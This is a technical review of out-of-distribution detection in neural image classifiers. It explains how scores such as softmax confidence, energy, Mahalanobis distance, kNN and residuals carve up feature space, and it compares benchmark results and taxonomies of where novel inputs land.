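# Where out-of-distribution inputs fall in a classifier's feature space, and which positions detectors catch or miss

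## Feature spaces, class regions and detection scores

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained classifier comes from the same distribution as the training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task arises because an ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of its training classes, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling noted in *Outside the Box* (2019). The probability it gives that class is a poor warning that an input is OOD. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

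Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from a trained network's activations or outputs without changing the network. Most of these scores depend only on the input's position in a feature space of several hundred or more dimensions, but they differ in which regions of that space count as in-distribution. Whether a detector catches an OOD input therefore depends on where the input lands and on the shape of the region the detector accepts.

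### The encoder, the linear head and the regions they create

A classifier network has two parts. The encoder, which comprises every layer except the last, turns an input $x$ into a list of $D$ numbers, the feature vector $z$. The feature space is the space of all such vectors. The linear head, the last layer, then computes one logit, or raw class score, for each of the $K$ classes:

$$\ell_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$$

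The vector $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$, and the number $b_c$ is its bias. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, worked with 512-dimensional features from a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, worked with 1,024-dimensional features from SwinV2-B, a transformer. The head condenses all these dimensions to one number per class, and a change in $z$ at right angles to every weight vector leaves the logits as they were.

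Class $c$ has a higher logit than class $j$ wherever $(w_c - w_j)\cdot z + b_c - b_j > 0$, which is one side of a flat boundary. The decision region of class $c$ is the set of points that satisfy all $K-1$ of these inequalities, so it is convex and has flat faces. Together the decision regions cover the entire space, leaving no part for "none of these". They typically extend to infinity. If the biases are zero, doubling $z$ doubles every logit and leaves the predicted class unchanged, so each decision region is a cone with its tip at the origin.

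The features of a class's ID inputs occupy only a small part of its decision region, called the class region. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet, trained to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, nine of the 512 principal directions accounted for about 70% of the features' variance. The ID features thus lie close to a thin sheet in the feature space and cluster by class within it. The gaps between class regions hold few or no ID features.

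The mismatch between the two kinds of region results from the training procedure. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for an input whose true class is $y$, averaged over the training inputs. It decreases as the network places those inputs further inside the correct decision region. It has no term for points where no training feature lies, so a logit can be as high there as it is among the training features.

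### Novel classes, changed appearance, and near and far OOD

*COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes two ways inputs can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the distribution of labels changes so much that new classes appear. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, for instance in lighting, style or image quality. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of a fox is an example of semantic shift, and a blurred photograph of a dog is an example of covariate shift. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, use five narrower categories: novel classes, distributional shifts such as altered brightness, sensor noise, anomalies so severe that the image loses its meaning, and adversarial inputs, in which small modifications cause confident errors.

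Benchmarks often use the term OOD more narrowly than its literal meaning. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, counts the blurred dog as ID because the classifier could still label it correctly, and reserves "OOD" for novel classes. Under these rules, a detector that flags the blurred dog makes an error, even though the image is literally out of distribution.

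Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other everyday objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they found similarity of meaning too ambiguous to judge, so they sorted the test sets by how well detectors performed on them. The finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the test sets were sorted.

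Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measured closeness with CLIP, a separate network that embeds images and text in a common space. For CIFAR-10, they put photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) in a middle group and left textures and scenes in the far group. The grouping depends on the measure used, and neither measure is a distance in the feature space of the classifier being tested.

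### Thresholds and measures of success

A detector computes a score $S(z)$ that should be high for ID inputs. It accepts an input as ID if $S(z) \geq \tau$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. In practice, the user picks the threshold $\tau$ from ID data alone, so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass (Liu, Owens and colleagues, *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2020). The usual fraction is 95%.

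The two most common measures in the literature are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 stands for the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. It is usually defined as the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half, as *In or Out?* (2023) explains. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

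A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs at a practical threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC was 0.899 on images of house numbers, but it missed 50.9% of them with the threshold set to reject 5% of ID inputs. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, its AUROC was 0.991 and it missed 4.3%.

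Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as positive, and this changes what FPR95 means. If ID inputs are positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through, as above. If OOD inputs are positive, the threshold is set so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD in version 1.5. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another but swap the two versions without explanation.

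The OOD-positive version also needs a different threshold for each OOD test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that this does not match real use, where a single threshold must serve for all inputs. AUROC avoids the confusion because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed, it stays the same when the sign of the scores and the roles of the classes are both reversed.

### Scores computed from the logits

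Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the probability of the predicted class. Dividing the softmax formula through by its largest term gives

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(z) = \max_c p_c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq \hat c} e^{-(\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_j)}}$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted class. Only the leads of the winning logit over its rivals enter the formula, and their common level drops out. The accepted region therefore consists of the decision regions with a strip missing along each boundary. With two classes and a threshold of 0.95, the winning logit must lead by at least $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94, so the strip is a slab of constant width. Beyond the strip, acceptance continues without limit.

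The maximum logit score keeps the common level:

$$S_{\text{max}}(z) = \max_c \ell_c$$

A max-logit detector with threshold $\tau$ accepts a point if at least one logit reaches $\tau$. Each condition $\ell_c \geq \tau$ describes a half-space, so the accepted region is the union of $K$ half-spaces, one per class. The flagged region is the rest of the feature space. It is convex with flat faces, and it contains the origin whenever $\tau$ exceeds every bias.

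The maximum logit came into use as a score for classifiers with many similar classes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Hendrycks and colleagues suspected in 2019 that softmax confidence drops for in-distribution images when several classes fit almost equally well. Suppose two dog breeds each have a logit of 15 and 998 other classes have logits of zero. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then about 0.5, which suggests low confidence, while the maximum logit of 15 still indicates a strong match with a known class.

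The energy score of Liu and colleagues adds up the evidence for all classes:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(z) = T\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, usually set to 1. (Strictly, energy is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs should have low energy.) The score always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $T\log K$, so its accepted region is a rounded version of the union of half-spaces, extending slightly further where several logits are high together.

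At $T=1$ the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so adding a constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the MSP. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19 to a house-number image with an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. Over six OOD test sets, with ID as the positive class, replacing MSP with energy lowered their average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, although on textures the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

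Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of training data. But adding the same amount to all $K$ logits of an input shifts its energy score by that amount without changing its softmax probabilities or training loss. Cross-entropy by itself therefore does not fix the level of the energy score, which can vary from input to input, and whether the score tracks density has to be tested empirically.

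### Scores computed from distances to ID features

Distance-based scores replace the half-spaces of the head with a description of where the training features lie. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, models each class as a Gaussian cloud and takes the distance to the nearest one:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(z) = -\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

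Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite the distance as a sum over the principal directions $u_i$ of $\Sigma$, whose variances are $\lambda_i$:

$$(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\big(u_i\cdot(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

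A deviation of one unit adds 1 to the distance along a direction with variance 1, and 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. The accepted region is a union of $K$ ellipsoids, one around each class mean, all with the same size, shape and orientation. They are narrow in directions where ID features hardly vary, and finite in every direction.

The single pooled covariance is a strong assumption, and Müller and Hein found that many networks violate it. If the features of a class were Gaussian in so many dimensions, their lengths $\lVert z\rVert$ would vary little. In SwinV2-B the lengths vary widely within and between classes. That network classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a hand-checked set of novel-class images. It missed 31.3% on a slightly less accurate transformer whose features fit the assumption better.

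Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector $z$ by its length before fitting the means and the covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. Because the score no longer depends on length, the accepted region changes from a set of finite ellipsoids to a set of cones extending from the origin. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) follows the Mahalanobis++ evaluation protocol, and *MM++* (2026) applies the method to concatenated features from several layers. Janiak and colleagues divide by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$ instead and report that the best $\beta$ varies by network and dataset.

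Kamoi and Kobayashi asked whether the class means matter at all. Their marginal Mahalanobis score uses one Gaussian for all ID features together, with overall mean $\mu_0$ and overall covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$S_{\text{marg}}(z) = -(z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The accepted region is a single large ellipsoid that covers the class regions and the gaps between them. Even so, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as OOD inputs, this score and the class-mean version both had an AUROC of 0.939, so class information did not measurably improve detection on that pair of datasets.

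The relative Mahalanobis score, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the nearest-class distance. The subtraction cancels deviations in directions that do not separate the class means once within-class spread is taken into account. When the feature space has at least as many dimensions as there are classes, the accepted region therefore consists of infinitely long tubes. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative score beat the ordinary one in most settings, and that the gains were largest on networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

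The $k$-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score drops the Gaussian altogether:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(z) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training feature. For $k=1$ the accepted region is the union of balls of equal radius around every training feature. For larger $k$ it contains the points that lie inside at least $k$ of those balls, so an isolated training feature no longer earns acceptance for its surroundings. The region can take any shape that the data take, at the price of storing the training features. Sun and colleagues, who brought the score into OOD detection in 2022, searched among features of unit length, which again turns the accepted region into cones.

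### Neighbour labels, residuals and boxes

The labels of the neighbours can serve as a signal as well as their distances. In Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), the detector finds the training inputs whose activations lie closest to those of the new input, at each layer of the network. As *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes the procedure, it then counts the neighbours from classes other than the majority class and compares the count with those for a held-out calibration set. For one layer the count is

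$$A(z) = \#\{\, i \in N_k(z) : y_i \neq \hat y \,\}$$

where $N_k(z)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours, $y_i$ their labels and $\hat y$ the majority label. Low disagreement means acceptance. Distance plays no part once the neighbours are known, so a point very far from all training data passes if its nearest neighbours share a label. The accepted region resembles that of MSP, with strips missing where neighbourhoods mix and no outer limit.

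A residual score measures how far a feature vector lies outside a subspace that captures most of the ID variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies the subspace. With the top $m$ principal directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, and the overall mean $\mu_0$ as before, the reconstruction of $z$ is $\hat z = PP^\top(z-\mu_0)+\mu_0$, and the score is

$$S_{\text{res}}(z) = -\lVert z - \hat z\rVert$$

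The accepted region is the set of all points within a fixed distance of an $m$-dimensional flat sheet, and it extends without limit along the sheet. In three dimensions with $m=2$, it is the slab between two parallel planes. A residual score alone therefore cannot distinguish a class region from a gap in the same sheet. ViM (Wang et al., 2022) compensates by converting the residual into an extra logit that is compared with the real ones. *CORE* (2026) also splits the feature vector into a part that carries classification confidence and an orthogonal residual.

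Box monitors come from software verification. For each class, Henzinger and colleagues record the activations of all correctly classified training inputs and group them into clusters. The minimum and maximum of every activation in a cluster define a box. At run time, the monitor accepts an input only if its activations fall inside a box for the predicted class. In their example, five training inputs of one class produce the activation pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 in the first activation and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second.

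The accepted region is a union of boxes with sides parallel to the axes, each cut off at the boundary of its decision region. It is finite and includes every input used to build the boxes, but it also includes corners with no training input nearby, such as (0.04, 0.39) in the example. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses a novel input that falls inside a box of its predicted class, and they suggest running another kind of detector in parallel.

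### What the benchmarks show

Zhang and colleagues tested most of these scores on the same networks. The figures below are AUROCs, averaged over the test sets in each group, for a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 classes and a ResNet-50 with ImageNet classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
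| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class mean | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| kNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

Maximum logit and energy perform almost identically, as expected from their similar accepted regions. On near-OOD inputs, the kNN score is the best of this group for CIFAR-10 but does worse than the logit-based scores for ImageNet, where the ordinary Mahalanobis score drops almost to chance. The order changes again on more recent networks. Across twelve vision transformers, Janiak and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 52.7% for MSP, 53.0% for maximum logit, 40.1% for kNN and 38.2% for ViM.

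Training method affects detection as well as architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method. None of the 21 detectors they tested was consistently best. Average detection performance rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then declined slightly. They attribute the decline to training methods such as blending pairs of images, which compress the feature space and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so that ID and OOD inputs overlap more. This hurt scores that depend on the network's output more than scores based on feature geometry.

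The definition of ID affects measured detection performance as much as the choice of score does. When Zhang and colleagues added images of known classes with a changed appearance to the ID test set, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet fell from 0.760 to 0.608. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a harder test, in which every ID image has a changed appearance and the OOD images differ from the training data only in their class. The AUROC was 0.613 for the maximum logit score and 0.594 for energy. In both tests, unfamiliar appearance affected the scores as well as unfamiliar classes did, and the scores could not reliably separate the two.

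## The positions a novel input can take

A detector reduces a position in several hundred dimensions to a single score, so two novel inputs with the same score can lie in different positions. Three distances distinguish most of these positions: the distance to the nearest class region, to the nearest decision boundary, and to the subspace that ID features occupy.

### Three distances and five positions

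The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances both measure how far a feature vector lies from the classes, but both require a convention for where a class region ends, because in-distribution (ID) features thin out gradually. A common choice is the contour that encloses 95% of a class's ID features.

The distance to a decision boundary depends on the linear head alone. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, define it for each rival class $c$ as the smallest change to the feature vector that makes the head predict $c$. For the nearest boundary this gives

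$$b(z) = \min_{c\neq\hat c}\frac{\ell_{\hat c}-\ell_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert}$$

The numerator is the winning logit's lead, and the denominator is how much of that lead is lost per unit step straight towards the boundary. For rivals further away, the fraction is only a lower bound, since a third class may already be winning at the point where $c$ overtakes $\hat c$. Liu and Qin measured a relative error below 1.5%. An exact formula is difficult because the closest point of a region with many faces may lie on an edge where several faces meet. Liu and Qin attribute the lack of a formula to non-convex decision regions, but the decision regions of a linear head are convex.

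The third distance is the residual $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert$ from the subspace fitted to ID features. The directions orthogonal to this subspace often overlap with the directions the head ignores, which are orthogonal to every weight vector. The two sets can differ because the subspace is fitted to the data, while the ignored directions depend on the head's weights.

| Position | Nearest class region | Nearest boundary | ID subspace |
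|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a class region | Within its edge | Usually far | Close |
| In a gap | Outside, with class regions on opposite sides | Often near | Close |
| Near the origin | Usually outside | Near, if the biases are small | Varies |
| Far from every class | Far outside, beyond all class regions | Often far | Close |
| Off to the side | Outside | Unaffected by a shift the head ignores | Far |

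The fourth measurement is the length $\lVert z\rVert$, which is the feature vector's distance from the origin. If the biases are zero, every boundary passes through the origin, so the distance $b(z)$ to the nearest boundary can never exceed $\lVert z\rVert$, and a short feature vector is always close to a boundary.

Distance alone cannot distinguish a gap from a far position, because a point in either may be equally far from the nearest class. Iannaccio and Vichi (2026), in *Nonparametric framework for the definition, adaptive detection and probabilistic interpretation of outliers*, separate the two using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Their method first flags a point as an outlier if its neighbours are unusually distant, using a threshold that limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution. It then classes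 the outlier as internal if it lies inside the hull of the regular points, and as external otherwise. Outliers in a gap between two classes are therefore internal, even though they lie outside the hull of each class. Iannaccio and Vichi also allow for outliers inside a single cluster's hull, in a hole where that cluster has few points. In hundreds of dimensions, the hull of a finite training set excludes most new ID features too, so the test is much less informative.

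### Near a boundary and far from the data

Moving a feature vector parallel to the nearest boundary leaves $b(z)$ unchanged but can take the vector any distance from the training data. Where two classes overlap, a point on the boundary between them can be surrounded by ID features. Evidence that an input is near a boundary is therefore not evidence that it is far from the data, or vice versa.

Research on classifiers that can decline to answer has long distinguished ambiguous inputs from novel ones. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970 and divides refusals into two kinds. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right label, for instance because classes overlap. Novelty rejection, which Dubuisson and Masson called distance rejection in 1993, applies to inputs too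 dissimilar to the training examples. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, since overlapping classes will still overlap. A novelty rejector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier, while an ambiguity rejector normally needs information from the classifier. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same division.

An input can also be far from the data and still have an obvious label. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of electronic components tested at temperatures from 10°C to 120°C, all of which fail above 100°C. A component at 500°C is far outside the training data, but it will almost certainly fail. An input equally far from the data in a perpendicular direction should leave more doubt about its label. This reasoning assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes. An input from a novel class at the same position in feature space would receive the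 same confident label, which would be wrong.

The three distances do constrain one another in places. Class regions lie close to the ID subspace, so a feature vector far from the subspace must also be far from every class region, although the reverse does not hold. There is a looser connection between the other two. Liu and Qin found that the average distance to the boundaries grows as features move away from the overall mean $\mu_0$ of the training features, for ID and OOD inputs alike. An OOD input far from the mean can therefore match the boundary distance of an ID input closer in. Their detector, fDBD, corrects for this by dividing one distance by the other. In the form that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also use in their comparison, the score is

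$$S_{\text{fDBD}}(z)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\frac{b_c(z)}{\lVert z-\mu_0\rVert}$$

where $b_c(z)$ is the fraction above for one rival class $c$.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, fDBD missed 31.1% of OOD images averaged over four test sets, against 44.9% for energy and 60.8% for MSP. The Mahalanobis score missed 7.6% of the images in iSUN but 85.9% of those in Places365, although both sets consist largely of photographs of scenes. Energy missed 27.5% and 42.8%, so it did worse than Mahalanobis on iSUN and better on Places365. We would expect such a reversal if the two test sets fell in different positions in feature space, but their positions cannot be determined from miss rates alone.

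### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a classifier has two equally common classes and a two-dimensional feature space. The features of one class centre on $(4,0)$ and those of the other on $(-4,0)$, both with unit covariance. The logits are $z_1$ and $-z_1$, so the boundary is the vertical line $z_1=0$, a point's distance from it is $|z_1|$, and $z_2$ does not affect the logits.

Each detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Since $z_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 around $\pm 4$, about 95% of ID inputs satisfy $|z_1|\geq 4-1.645=2.355$. Softmax confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2|z_1|})$, so its threshold is 0.991. The energy score is $|z_1|+\log(1+e^{-2|z_1|})$, so its threshold is 2.36. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is the sum of two squared standard normal variables, so its threshold is 5.99, which 5% of ID inputs exceed.

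The fourth detector fits a single Gaussian to both classes together. Its variance along $z_1$ is 17, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 16 from the distance between the class centres and the overall mean. The squared distance is therefore $z_1^2/17+z_2^2$, and the cut is about 4.9.

| Point | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance, single Gaussian |
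|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 0.3), near a class centre | 0.9997 | 4.00 | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| B (3, 1.5), inside a class region | 0.998 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.78 |
| C (0, 0), in the gap | 0.500, caught | 0.69, caught | 16, caught | 0 |
| D (12, 0), far along a class direction | 1.000 | 12.00 | 64, caught | 8.47, caught |
| E (4, 10), far off to the side | 0.9997 | 4.00 | 100, caught | 100.9, caught |
| *Caught if* | *below 0.991* | *below 2.36* | *above 5.99* | *above 4.9* |

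All four detectors miss A and B. About 96% of ID inputs lie further from their class centre than A does, so a class-wise Mahalanobis detector strict enough to catch A would reject nearly all of them. Catching B would mean rejecting about 20% of ID inputs.

The softmax and energy scores catch only C. They agree on every point because both depend only on $|z_1|$ in this symmetric case, though not in classifiers generally. D has the most familiar energy score of the five points. E has the same logits as A, so no score computed from the logits can distinguish them.

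Unlike softmax, the single Gaussian misses C, which lies in the gap between the classes. C is at the overall mean, so it receives the best possible score. The class-wise distance catches C, D and E, but it catches C only because the classes are far enough apart. If the centres were at $(\pm 2,0)$, the squared distance at C would be only 4, and the class-wise detector would miss it, while softmax would still catch it.

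The main principal direction of the ID features is $z_1$, which accounts for 17/18 of their variance. A residual score that uses only this direction as its principal subspace measures $|z_2|$ and has a cut of 1.96, so it catches only E. The fDBD score becomes $|z_1|/\lVert z\rVert$, with a cut of about 0.87. It catches E, which scores 0.37, but misses D, which scores the maximum of 1. The score is undefined at C, where it is zero divided by zero, and a tiny step away from C gives 1 in the horizontal direction and 0 in the vertical.

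The class-wise detector is also the only one of the four in the table whose accepted region matches the class regions. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) calls everything outside the support of the training samples open space, and defines open space risk as the fraction of the region labelled as a known class that is open space. In the example, the two class regions are circles of radius 2.45, which together cover about 3% of a disc of radius 20 around the origin. The head also assigns a known class to the other 97%, and this open fraction approaches 1 as the disc grows.

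Unlimited acceptance matters only if inputs reach the far parts of the space. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) plotted the accepted regions directly, using a small convolutional network with a two-dimensional feature layer. Softmax thresholds accepted unbounded regions, but unknown inputs rarely landed there and gathered around the origin instead, so position C was more realistic than position D for that network.

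### The five types of Kaur and colleagues

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) made the best-known attempt to match detectors to positions. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, they argued that there are several kinds of OOD inputs and that no single score detects them all. They borrowed two terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty is high for an input near a classification boundary, and epistemic uncertainty is high for an input far from the training data.

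They distinguish five types:

1. Inputs far from all ID data.
2. Inputs outside every class that a single Gaussian fitted to all ID data would still accept.
3. Inputs close to the boundary between two classes.
4. Inputs far from their nearest class along a direction in which that class varies widely.
5. Inputs that deviate from their nearest class along a direction in which it hardly varies, so that even a small deviation is a warning.

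The types can overlap, as with point C of the worked example, which belongs to both type 2 and type 3. More importantly, no type covers a novel input inside a class region, such as point A or B, both of which every detector in the example missed.

To test the idea, Kaur and colleagues trained a classifier on two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons and gave its penultimate layer two dimensions. They then placed three clusters of OOD points: one far from all the data, one outside both classes but within the single Gaussian, and one near the decision boundary. These are the far, off-class and boundary clusters in the table. All rates are for detectors that accept 95% of ID inputs.

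| Detector | OOD points caught | Clusters it failed to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, single Gaussian | 39.09% | Off-class, boundary |
| Softmax confidence | 60.91% | Far |
| PCA residual, fitted class by class | 80.91% | Boundary |
| Labels of nearest neighbours | 15% | Far, off-class |

Combining detectors caught more of the OOD points. Neighbour labels and the single Gaussian together caught 54.09%, adding the class-wise residual raised this to 95.91%, and adding softmax raised it to 99.55%. These percentages are all consistent with a total of 220 OOD points, which would mean the full combination missed one.

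In a second paper, *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) report that neighbour labels and the class-wise residual reach 95.91% by themselves, so the single Gaussian added nothing to that pair. This rate is exactly the sum of the two detectors' separate rates, which suggests that they caught different points. Softmax and the single Gaussian, by contrast, caught only 62.73% together, although their separate rates add up to 100%.

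The way the scores were combined may explain this shortfall. The second paper defines an input as OOD if its class prediction is too uncertain or its probability under the ID density is too low. The experiments, however, use a weighted sum, so a normal value on one score can cancel an abnormal value on the other. In the worked example, if softmax and the single Gaussian are each set to accept 97.5% of ID inputs, rejecting any input that either one rejects would catch C, D and E while rejecting at most 5% of ID inputs.

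### From half-moons to photographs

Kaur and colleagues combined a Mahalanobis distance, a class-wise PCA residual, a softmax score on a slightly altered input (as in ODIN) and a measure of how consistently the nearest neighbours deviate from the input. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination caught 85.90% of house-number images, compared with 72.89% for Mahalanobis, 63.57% for ODIN and 44.69% for plain softmax. The gap was smaller for Tiny ImageNet images, of which the combination caught 95.19% and Mahalanobis 94.26%.

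A harder test used sea, road, bee and butterfly images from CIFAR-100, which resemble the ships, automobiles and birds of CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-34, the combination caught 61.11% of them, while softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis each caught between 37% and 39%. One fixed set of components caught 51.11% in the second paper. The combination caught only 17.4% of images from STL-10, but that is hard to call a failure because nine of the ten STL-10 classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

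The half-moon ranking did not carry over to photographs. The class-wise residual was the best single detector on the half-moons, but on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 it caught 2.46% of house numbers, 4.66% of Tiny ImageNet and 2.06% of LSUN, a set of scene photographs, all below the 5% that flagging inputs at random would catch. On a ResNet-34 trained on house numbers, the same residual caught 88.18% of CIFAR-10 images and beat every other single score. The best detector evidently depends on the network as well as on the kind of input.

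The combination also needs examples of OOD inputs to set its weights. Kaur and colleagues fitted them by logistic regression, using adversarially perturbed ID images for the ResNet-50 results above and a small sample of the real OOD data for the ResNet-34 results. These examples give the combination a substantial advantage over a detector tuned on ID data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that only a few feature dimensions help to detect a given kind of OOD input, and that ID data do not reveal which ones. With weights fitted on perturbed images, the combination sometimes did worse than one of its components. On a DenseNet trained on house numbers, Mahalanobis alone caught more OOD inputs in all three tests, including 97.03% of CIFAR-10 images against the combination's 94.87%.

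Kaur and colleagues also never measured where the photographs landed in feature space. They illustrate the types with a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. On it they point to four CIFAR-100 images, two that appear far from every class and two that appear between classes. The Mahalanobis detector missed all four. Either the two that look far away were not far in the original feature space, or they were far in a way that the fitted covariance discounted, and the plot does not show which.

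Even the half-moon result depends on how the network arranges its features. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) trained an ordinary network on a similar pair of moons and found that OOD points well separated from both classes in input space landed on top of class data in feature space, a problem called feature collapse. Collapsed points occupy the position of A or B, and combining scores computed from the same features cannot detect them.

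### Other taxonomies of position

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier scheme with two types of out-of-distribution input. Vernekar and colleagues assume that images of each class lie near a thin curved sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Type I inputs lie close to the sheet but off it, and type II inputs lie on the sheet near the edge of the data. They produced both types with a generative network. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, moving off the sheet mostly changed background pixels, while moving to its edge changed the object itself.

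The two types resemble "off to the side" and "just outside a class region", but they describe positions in pixel space. Vernekar and colleagues object to feature-space detection because ID and OOD are properties of the input, and a classifier's features are not guaranteed to preserve the difference. Feature collapse, in which OOD inputs are mapped to the same features as ID inputs, supports their objection.

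Several later methods divide the feature space into two parts. *WDiscOOD* (2023) uses one subspace in which the classes differ and a residual subspace that holds what they share, and measures a distance in each. *CORE* instead splits the space according to the logits, and can separate ID and OOD inputs that have identical logits but different residuals, such as A and E in the worked example. A two-part division handles sideways deviations well but does not by itself show whether a point lies in a gap between the classes or beyond them.

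*GEODE* (2026) describes a feature vector's position by the cosine of the angle between it and the nearest class mean. OOD features made by shuffling the components of ID features had an average maximum cosine of about 0.1, which *GEODE* treats as far-OOD. Auxiliary OOD images from classes related to the training classes reached 0.71, which it calls "boundary-adjacent". Cosine ignores length, so it can't distinguish positions that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. D, which is three times as far out as a class centre, would have a cosine of 1.

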